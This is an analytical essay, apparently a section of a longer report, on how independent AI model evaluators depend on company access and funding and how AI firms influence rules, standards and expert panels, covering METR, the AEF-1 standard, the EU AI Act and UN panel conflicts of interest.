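Voluntary access can also shrink without any confrontation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged the terms to fall short of the pledge. He was also glad that OpenAI had made the agreements at all, since nobody had forced it to. An assessor who thought the terms too weak could decline them, but could not hold Altman to his promise.

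*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "control gap". The paper examined who designed the evaluations in twelve African projects and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and models behind them. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had partial independence at most. The paper counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasted, but free credits from a provider only partly, because the provider can take them back.

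Adan and colleagues found a similar division among the national institutes. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tests about fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. Nothing in the published record shows Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues worked from documents, and their result partly follows from their definitions, since they count the ability to keep testing as part of independence. Still, they show that evaluators can depend on parties other than companies, since an institute that is independent of OpenAI may still need another government's computers.

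The EU AI Office's legal rights of access limit what companies can withhold, and a company cannot easily hide a model that it sells to everyone. But researchers who probe a released model still risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, and some have called for a legal safe harbour.

### What companies gain from a good report

A favourable report can help a company release a model on time and reassure its customers, investors and lawmakers. METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's record share sale, when a damaging finding could have cost the company a lot of money. Bak-Coleman notes, citing METR's own disclosures, that one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time. This does not show that the talks changed the report.

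Companies may nevertheless want strict reviewers. Approval from an evaluator who never objects is worth little, so a company with a safe model has a reason to hire one whose approval is hard to get. A company also benefits from learning about a dangerous flaw before it causes an accident. Anthropic adds that it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions it cannot fully explain in public, and that outside evaluators can examine the evidence and report their reasoning.

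This is a serious objection, but it holds only if the audience can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. Large customers and regulators may be able to. If most investors can't, a lenient review impresses them just as much as a strict one and is less likely to delay the product. The company also probably wants credibility most when it expects good news, and its promise to accept criticism becomes harder to keep if the evaluator finds a problem that would cost billions to fix.

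How companies react to bad findings gives some indication of how much they fear them. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, with 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 179 of these as significant risks. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response in which the company credited the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower.

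If companies can ignore most adverse findings, those findings must do them little harm, so the companies have less reason to punish the evaluators. But an evaluator that risks its access to give a warning then achieves little. Governments did not often act on the findings either. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and binding action for only one.

### The cost of an adverse report

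A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how dependence creates pressure. Suppose that an evaluator values future access to a company's models at 10 units, in whatever combination of money, influence and interesting work it cares about. If it publishes a favourable report, it has a 5% chance of losing access anyway, perhaps because the company changes its plans. If it publishes an adverse report, the chance rises to 30%. The expected cost of the adverse report is the extra risk multiplied by the value of access:

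(0.30 − 0.05) × 10 = 2.5 units

The evaluator will still publish if it values telling the truth at more than 2.5 units, and many evaluators would. In borderline cases, the 2.5 units may be enough to determine whether it publishes.

Only the difference between the two probabilities creates the pressure. Evaluators would have no reason to flatter a company that dropped 30% of them at random. A legal right to access would reduce the difference to zero. An evaluator with many other companies to test might value access to this company at 2 units instead of 10, which would cut the expected loss to 0.5.

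The field can become more lenient even if no evaluator makes this calculation or is influenced by it. At the same invented rates, if 100 strict evaluators each published an adverse report every year and 100 lenient ones never did, about 34 of the strict evaluators and 86 of the lenient ones would still have access after three years. Strict evaluators would have gone from half of the field to less than a third.

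The usual reply is that evaluators depend on their reputation, and one caught hiding a danger may lose its donors, its best staff and its influence. Suppose an evaluator that softens a report has a 10% chance of being exposed and would lose 20 units if it were. Its expected loss is then 2 units, which is still less than the 2.5 units it would lose by reporting honestly. The two losses are equal when the chance of exposure is 12.5%, and above that even an evaluator that cares only about its own interests does better by being honest.

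Concern for reputation discourages evaluators from being lenient only if their errors are likely to be exposed. Once a model is public, other researchers can test it and expose any evaluator that wrongly called it safe. They may find it harder to prove that a cautious sentence in a pre-release report should have been a warning. Having several organisations test the same model, as the AI Evaluator Forum proposes, makes exposure more likely. But an evaluator also has a reputation among AI companies, which could suffer if they see it as difficult.

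The need to protect a valuable reputation does not always keep an auditor honest. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron, ignored signs of fraud. Andersen did so despite having a large and valuable reputation to protect, though one scandal cannot show how often this happens.

There is little direct evidence that AI evaluators soften their findings, and some evidence against it. The British and American institutes reported that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude, even though both institutes relied on Anthropic's goodwill for access. The 211 adverse findings in the Belfer Center study also show that evaluators do publish bad news. But nobody can count the findings that evaluators never published. According to TIME, the British institute often kept its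 results private for security and intellectual property reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether it had withheld a result for those reasons or because publishing it would have been inconvenient.

### How suppression weakens a good report

Even occasional suppression can matter, because it changes what readers should conclude from the reports they see. In a second example, also with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of new models are unsafe, and that a test catches 80% of the unsafe ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe and the test catches 160. Suppose also that evaluators suppress half of these adverse findings and issue favourable reports instead.

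| Out of 1,000 models | All findings published | Half of adverse findings suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, favourable report | 800 | 800 |
| Unsafe, missed by the test | 40 | 40 |
| Unsafe, caught but reported as safe | 0 | 80 |
| All favourable reports | 840 | 920 |
| Share of favourable reports that are wrong | 4.8% | 13.0% |

If reporting is honest, a favourable report lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 4.8%. If half of the adverse findings are suppressed, it lowers the chance only to about 13%. A reader who does not know about the suppression will still believe the 4.8% figure and underestimate the risk by almost two-thirds.

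The general formula, where *p* is the share of models that are unsafe, *d* the share of those that the test catches and *s* the share of adverse findings that evaluators suppress, is:

chance that a favourably reported model is unsafe = *p* × (1 − *d* × (1 − *s*)) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d* × (1 − *s*))

Suppressing unfavourable results has the same effect on readers as using a worse test. If a test catches 80% of unsafe models but evaluators hide half of its unfavourable results, readers are no better informed than they would be by a fully reported test that catches 40%. If evaluators hid every unfavourable result, a favourable report would leave the chance that the model is unsafe at 20%, the same as before the test.

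In this example, adverse reports keep their full value as evidence, because pressure to be lenient gives nobody a reason to invent a danger. Favourable reports lose value, even when they are honest, because readers can't tell which evaluators suppress findings and so have to discount every favourable report. This also hurts companies with safe models, so they have an interest in evaluators that nobody can pressure.

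### The value of industry experience

An overseer that excluded everyone with industry experience might miss dangers that an insider would spot. The British institute, which hires from the AI companies, quickly won the industry's respect for its testing, according to TIME. Private evaluators recruit from the companies too. Bak-Coleman criticises these ties, citing Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. But that background could reasonably be considered an advantage in finding where OpenAI's procedures might fail.

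As a rough comparison with the second example, suppose that a fully independent evaluator with less experience catches 60% of unsafe models instead of 80%, and publishes everything it finds. A favourable report from this evaluator leaves a 9.1% chance that the model is unsafe, compared with 13% for the expert who suppresses half of the adverse findings. The expert would be the better choice if the independent evaluator caught less than 40% of unsafe models. If the expert suppressed only one adverse finding in ten, the independent evaluator would have to catch 72% to do as well.

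Inexperience can also produce false alarms. If the less experienced evaluator wrongly flagged 10% of the safe models as unsafe, it would issue 80 false warnings along with 120 correct ones, and companies and governments would soon start ignoring it. So the objection is correct that independence cannot make up for serious incompetence. How much competence is worth giving up for independence depends on how often experts who rely on companies withhold warnings, which nobody has measured.

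A former employee who has sold their shares and is not looking for a job at the company can offer inside experience without most of the conflict of interest. But their knowledge of the company goes out of date quickly as it changes its models and methods. Even an overseer staffed entirely by former insiders would therefore need continued access, which the company can usually refuse outside the EU.

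## How companies influence rules, standards and expert panels

Companies can also affect oversight before anyone tests a model, by helping to decide what the rules require and who advises the people writing them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology law, argues that the companies' lead in knowledge and resources and the speed of innovation make AI especially prone to regulatory capture. It is harder to establish whether capture has happened, partly because people use the word for several things.

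### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler started the modern debate about industry influence on regulation with his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, rejecting the view that governments regulate to correct market failures. A government can shut out new competitors or hand out subsidies, so companies have a reason to pay for influence over it.

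The theory depends on gains and losses being spread unevenly. If a rule moves $1 billion a year from 250 million consumers to five companies, each company gains $200 million, which can pay for many lobbyists. Each consumer loses $4 and so has little reason to find out that the rule exists.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. According to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, he also overclaimed by presenting capture as the general rule. Economists who followed him mostly worried about established companies that want strict rules to keep rivals out. Later writers also worried about weak rules and lax enforcement, which are the bigger concern in AI safety.

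An American agency has to consider the public comments it receives before it issues a final rule. A company that sends in large amounts of complicated technical material uses up the agency's time, and groups without engineers can't keep up with the argument. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls this information capture, and it needs no bribes or favours. James Kwak, another legal scholar, wrote about cultural capture in financial regulation, where officials came to share the industry's outlook because they identified with bankers, knew them socially or looked up to them. Cultural capture is very hard to detect because the official sincerely believes that the lenient decision is the right one.

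Capture takes so many forms that almost any disappointing rule can look like an example of it. Carpenter and Moss (2013), who edited a book on preventing capture, set a stricter standard. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires an accuser to show that regulation repeatedly moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A bad rule is not enough evidence, because legislators also make mistakes without industry influence. A second ProMarket essay adds that a rule whose costs exceed its benefits may be unwise without being captured. Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree, so a partly captured agency can still do some useful work.

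This standard is hard to meet for AI, where people disagree about what the public interest requires, but a looser one would count every meeting between a company and an official.

### Channels of influence in Washington

The most direct evidence on how AI companies try to influence American policy comes from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They approached no employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

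| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling lawmakers that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that need computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
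| Status | 7 | Presenting "builders" as the only people who understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting events |

Agenda-setting came up more often than ordinary lobbying. Companies can steer a debate by proposing a default, such as a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then use as a starting point. They can also choose the measurements, and an official who is right about the policy may then lose the argument over technical details. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

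Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence they had. Most feared weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is some evidence against applying the older theory to AI.

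The counts show how many experts raised a channel, not how well it works. Showing the experts a list probably also prompted some answers they would not have thought of themselves. The interviews took place before anyone in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing a law on general-purpose AI, and several experts expected the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry, to matter more once there were rules to interpret. They already had examples of such moves. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A former top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

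### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often such tactics appear. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, retaliation against whistleblowers and hyping the technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances, 79 in a first set of 25 articles and 170 in a second set of 75.

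The researchers chose the two sets of articles differently, so the results need separate treatment. They drew the 25 articles from ones they had been sharing with each other because the articles dealt with capture, and used them to test the list. For the other 75, they began with 24,629 search results from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the AI Act. They kept only Reuters reports and sampled from the relevant ones. (The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, describes all 100 articles as coverage of these events.) Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. The Reuters figures better reflect ordinary news coverage, but they probably understate lobbying, since most of it happens in private.

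The headline number, 249, also depends a lot on judgement. Before they conferred, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. Discussion can correct simple oversights, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a noticeably different number.

A bigger difficulty is that many of the 27 mechanisms would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. Disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, for example on copyright or privacy, were among the most frequent. A company that trains a model on books without permission may be breaking the law, but that alone doesn't change how any regulator behaves. The list also includes "playing victim", which could apply to almost any company that complains about a rule in public. Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and doesn't measure how much capture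 has occurred. It is more useful as a catalogue of tactics to watch for. Four of the ten revolving-door cases bear directly on conflicts of interest, because they involved officials in the United States or Britain who held a stake in a company while in office.

The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied these tactics. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Some of these arguments may be correct even though they serve companies' interests, and counting how often they appear can't settle whether they are.

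### The evidence that regulators receive

If information capture were happening through public comments, companies should be giving regulators unusually large amounts of technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American rule proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and compared the results by type of commenter.

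In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may be leaving formal legal arguments to their associations.

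Tran and colleagues conclude that little evidence supports the idea that public comments alone cause information capture. That seems right about citations, but the study doesn't test much of what worried Wagner. She was concerned about the sheer volume of material, and the comparison holds length constant. The researchers also removed reports and other documents attached to comments, which would account for much of that volume. And a company's most valuable evidence is often unpublished data about its own models, which needs no citation.

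Just 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses, produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research and often good, but an official who relies on one can't assume that an independent expert has checked it.

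A company can supply evidence to an agency without changing the agency's rule. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on American agencies, which found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. Yet Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the comments an agency cited led to no change in the binding text. Love thinks that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. It is too early to tell how much comments change AI rules, because many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a regulation.

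### Lobbying and election spending

Companies can also bypass the comment process and speak to politicians directly. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Some imbalance is to be expected, since companies have more at stake than most groups, but officials who meet mostly with industry will probably be more familiar with its concerns. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to what a company is asking for.

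The AI industry's election funding has grown quickly. American law lets groups called super PACs raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues describe pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", and name the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as backers. Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman support, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments for the 2026 midterm elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

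Such spending can affect policy even when it doesn't change election results. A legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. This could happen without anyone asking the legislator for anything, which makes the influence nearly impossible to trace. The spending also indirectly affects the bodies that oversee AI companies, because elected politicians set those bodies' budgets and powers.

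### Expert panels at the UN and in the EU

Governments that want advice from someone other than a lobbyist can appoint a panel of scientists, but scientists without industry ties are in short supply. One medical journal had the same problem when it could find no dermatologist without such ties.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Some members come from the private sector, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. They serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly asks them to disclose conflicts of interest.

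It is less clear how the UN's AI panel handles conflicts of interest after they are disclosed. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member states decides the rules, including the conflict-of-interest policy. Governments could not agree on a similar arrangement for AI and adopted a vague resolution, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the panel's first report for not disclosing how much its funders gave or explaining how the panel manages their influence. The report names the funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

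In September 2026, Ahmed alleged in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed. According to the article, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but this does not show that anyone altered a finding. It would help to know whether the donors still hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether panel members with ties to the donors wrote about the companies. A shared donor proves little by itself. For example, the AI Accountability Lab, where Birhane works, also lists an Omidyar group among its funders, yet it has accused AI companies of capture in very strong terms.

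Recusal is at least practical on a 40-member panel, where a member with a conflict can sit out a chapter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a stricter design in its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The core committee would consist of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and each working group could add at most three specialists with industry ties. The panel would get inside knowledge without letting insiders outvote everyone else. However, the rule would shrink the pool of candidates for the core committee, and a ban on "direct" ties would not necessarily exclude someone who depends on a tech investor's foundation.

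Governments also put pressure on expert panels. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tech Policy Press considers a greater threat to that panel's independence than its funding. A separate UN-backed body, the AI for Good Global Commission, does not try to exclude industry. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it, and its members include Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to Common Dreams. Readers can at least see who its members are, though they may confuse the commission with the scientific panel.

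The EU has a firmer rule, set in law. Article 68 of the AI Act requires members of the EU's scientific panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must manage any conflicts. There is good reason for the rules to be stricter than the UN's, because the panel can alert the AI Office to models that may pose serious risks, so its members' judgement can have legal consequences. The independence requirement plainly excludes a Google employee, but it is less clear that it covers someone whose research depends on a foundation with AI shares, which is close to the situation Ahmed described at the UN. The published declarations are important because of this uncertainty.

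The EU panel also depends on other bodies to act on some of its advice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance systems, notes that only three of the 27 member states had named both required national authorities by early 2025.

### European standards and the code of practice

The AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy for a high-risk system. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee on AI that turns these requirements into instructions engineers can follow. National standards bodies send the experts, many of whom work for companies. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act, so the committee's technical choices can determine what the law means in practice.

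Standards work takes years of meetings, which a large company can pay an engineer to attend but a university or consumer group usually can't. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry has more resources for this work, and another thought that too many industry members could lead to capture. A third suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the AI committees. The claim of deliberate delay came from only one interview, and standards work is slow even when everyone is trying to finish. But delay could greatly benefit a company that would have to change its products once the standard is finished.

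The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which contains the testing period of 20 business days, went through a more open process. Independent experts chaired the drafting groups, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, where the drafters learned how companies test and release models in practice and the companies could object a second time.

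Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this would be a reasonable start to a case for capture, because companies had pressed for changes and the text moved in a direction they wanted. A full case would also have to show that the pressure caused the change. The drafters may have had other reasons, including doubts about how much the Act allowed the code to require, and European governments had their own worries about competitiveness. Comparing each draft with the companies' written submissions would test this better than comparing the first draft with the last.

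Most of the leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The refusals suggest that the code still included terms that at least two companies disliked, but they don't show that it was strict enough.

### Whether participation is capture

Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical expertise and knowledge of what companies are doing. Rules written without that participation can fail. For example, a law might apply to any model whose initial training uses more than a fixed amount of computing power. If developers have found ways to get the same abilities by using more computing power after initial training, the law will miss dangerous models, and company engineers may be the first to notice.

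Technical advice from companies can also create loopholes. One interviewee said that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act so that the Act would cover fewer models. A company might object that a threshold is too low because it covers harmless systems or because it covers the company's own product, and the technical memo could look identical in both cases. Officials can ask independent specialists whether the argument is sound, and look at whether the company ever offers corrections that would cost it money. Publishing the memo lets others make the same checks. Officials can do this without excluding companies, but they need someone outside the companies who understands the memo.

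Companies also lobby against one another, which gives officials some protection. Developers of open models want exemptions that developers of closed models don't need. A large company may want the law to require its existing safety practices, so that only its competitors have to change. When rivals disagree, each has a reason to point out the weaknesses in the other's argument, and an official who listens to both may learn more than from either alone.

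*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and many other established groups. Like AI companies, these groups could try to capture a regulator, and they would probably want rules that are too strict. An official who resisted AI companies could therefore still serve another group's private interest.

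Rivalry between AI companies helps only on questions where they want different things. Brockman and Anthropic have funded opposing sides in American elections, yet OpenAI and Anthropic could still agree that each company should decide which outsiders see its unreleased models.

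## What independence requires, and how written standards test it

Nearly every evaluator describes itself as independent, so it helps to check each part of independence separately. An evaluator that takes no company money may still let the company cut material from its report, and one with a legal right to see a model may have no say in which tests it runs.

Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement about methods and results, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, data and model access. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time.

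### The parts of independence

| Part | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and governance | Does an AI company own part of the evaluator or choose its board? | Investment announcements, company filings |
| Money | Who pays, and does the payment depend on the findings? | Accounts, donor lists |
| Staff ties | Do the people doing the work own shares in the company, have close friends there or want a job there? | Staff declarations |
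| Choice of questions | Who decided what to test, and how? | The evaluation agreement |
| Access | Could the evaluator see what it needed, for long enough? | The agreement; the evaluator's account of its work |
| Control of the text | Who can cut or delay the report? | The agreement; any note on redactions |
| Protection from retaliation | What can the company do to the evaluator after a bad finding? | The agreement, the law, and what happened last time |

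Outsiders can often answer the questions about ownership and money from public documents. The answers to the others mostly depend on contracts, which companies tend to keep confidential, or on what staff choose to declare.

A company's own safety team has excellent access but meets almost none of the other requirements for independence. Two of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied were at the other extreme. One critiqued a medical benchmark, the other reviewed research on AI in higher education, and both had full control over their questions. Neither needed to run a model, so no company could stop the work by withdrawing one. For the same reason, neither could have revealed anything about an unreleased system.

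The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal claim to access than almost any other overseer. Yet Adan and colleagues give it as their example of "execution without design", because in the international network's joint testing it ran tests that others had designed. That is to be expected in a joint exercise, where somebody has to write the tests, but it shows that a right to see a model doesn't give an overseer the expertise or the authority to decide what to look for.

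METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can work without a fee and still lack full control over what it publishes. METR took no payment for its November 2026 assessment apart from free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

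METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they can't check whether that evidence justifies the conclusion. METR itself found that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

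In a September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed narrowing redaction rights to allow only time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, and much of that would probably count as intellectual property. The Forum's rule therefore might not have prevented much of METR's evidence from being redacted, although the redactions would eventually have expired.

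### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum's main attempt to make independence checkable is a standard called AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", which it published on 4 December 2025. Kalkar and colleagues list Conrad Stosz as its first author. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

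Evaluators wrote the standard by which they now declare themselves independent. Many professions began by writing their own standards, and people who have negotiated with AI companies know which terms cause trouble. But the drafters also had an interest in a standard that they could meet. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), an academic survey of the field, notes that an outside body, the European AI Office, endorsed the standard's key provisions. That endorsement carries some weight, though the Office receives technical assistance from METR, one of the standard's contributors.

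AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, enough time to be thorough, and the freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. These conditions cover the choice of questions, access and part of the control over the text.

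The clauses that deal with conflicts of interest are the ones in dispute. Bak-Coleman quotes or describes four of them.

| Clause | What it covers | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the company whose system is under test | Prohibition |
| 2.4 | Potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | Duty to disclose |
| 2.4(3) | Equity, including a stake that a competitor holds in the evaluator | Duty to disclose |
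| 2.4(5) | Evaluation staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor | Question on the checklist |

Of these four, only clause 2.2 is a prohibition, and its wording is narrow. It requires that the company "did not exercise" control over the evaluator. Read literally, a company that could dismiss an evaluator's director but never did so would satisfy the clause. Yet the power alone creates a conflict of interest, because the director knows the company has it. Replacing "did not exercise" with "did not have" would fix this.

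An evaluator fills in the checklist at the end of AEF-1 and publishes it with the report. The question under 2.4(5) is whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors. According to Bak-Coleman, METR correctly answered "No" in its November assessment, because the evaluator who was in talks about a job at Anthropic did not yet have one.

Bak-Coleman knows about the talks because METR revealed them elsewhere in its disclosures, as the general duty in clause 2.4 arguably required. So the standard as a whole got the information to the public, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed it. A less careful evaluator could have answered "No" without mentioning the talks anywhere.

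### How other policies compare

METR's conflict policy uses the reasonable-outsider test instead of a checklist. The test covers anything that would worry a reasonable person, whether job talks, a sister's shares or an old consulting contract, so it avoids the gaps a list would have. Its weakness is that METR itself judges what an outsider would think, and staff who know a colleague to be honest may not be good at guessing how suspicious a stranger would be.

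METR refuses donations from the staff of frontier companies, while Transluce accepts money from Anthropic employees and discloses how much. METR's rule is safer, but Transluce's openness at least lets readers judge for themselves, and refusing the money might have greatly limited the work a young organisation could do. Each policy is stricter than AEF-1 in one respect. METR bans a kind of donation that the standard apparently permits, and Transluce discloses a kind that, on Bak-Coleman's reading, the standard lets evaluators leave out.

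METR has another tie to AI companies that rules about money would not cover. Its 2025 progress report describes continuing support for companies as they develop their safety policies. An evaluator that helps a company write a policy and later judges the company's performance under it is partly reviewing its own work. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and their rules restrict it even when the advice was free.

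Medical rules on conflicts of interest are older and mostly shorter. By Bak-Coleman's count, the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors runs to about a page, while AEF-1 runs to about 19. The comparison is a little unfair because AEF-1 also covers access, computing power and methods. His criticism of AEF-1's 39 references is stronger. Almost all of them concern AI, and about a third are to work by those close to the Forum. Medicine has debated conflicts of interest for decades, and the drafters seem to have made little use of that debate.

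Two rules from science and medicine are directly relevant to gaps in AEF-1. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which jointly write treatment guidelines, count a tie to any company whose product competes with one under discussion. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. This uses the expert's knowledge while limiting the harm from the conflict, and AEF-1 has no obvious equivalent.

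In medicine, an author who wants to publish in a journal also has to satisfy an editor, who can ask further questions or reject the paper. An AI evaluator usually publishes on its own website and completes its own checklist, and redrafting the Forum's standard would not change that. The research on disclosure found that warnings work better when they come from a third party.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

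Bak-Coleman opens his case with a comic story about a brother and sister, both rag dolls, who start an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the company. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and accepts. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

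He is probably right about the prompts, but clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts in general, and the brother in the story would break it several times. An evaluator could therefore break the standard without giving a false answer on the checklist. This is still a serious fault, because most people will fill in the checklist and few will think hard about the clause behind it.

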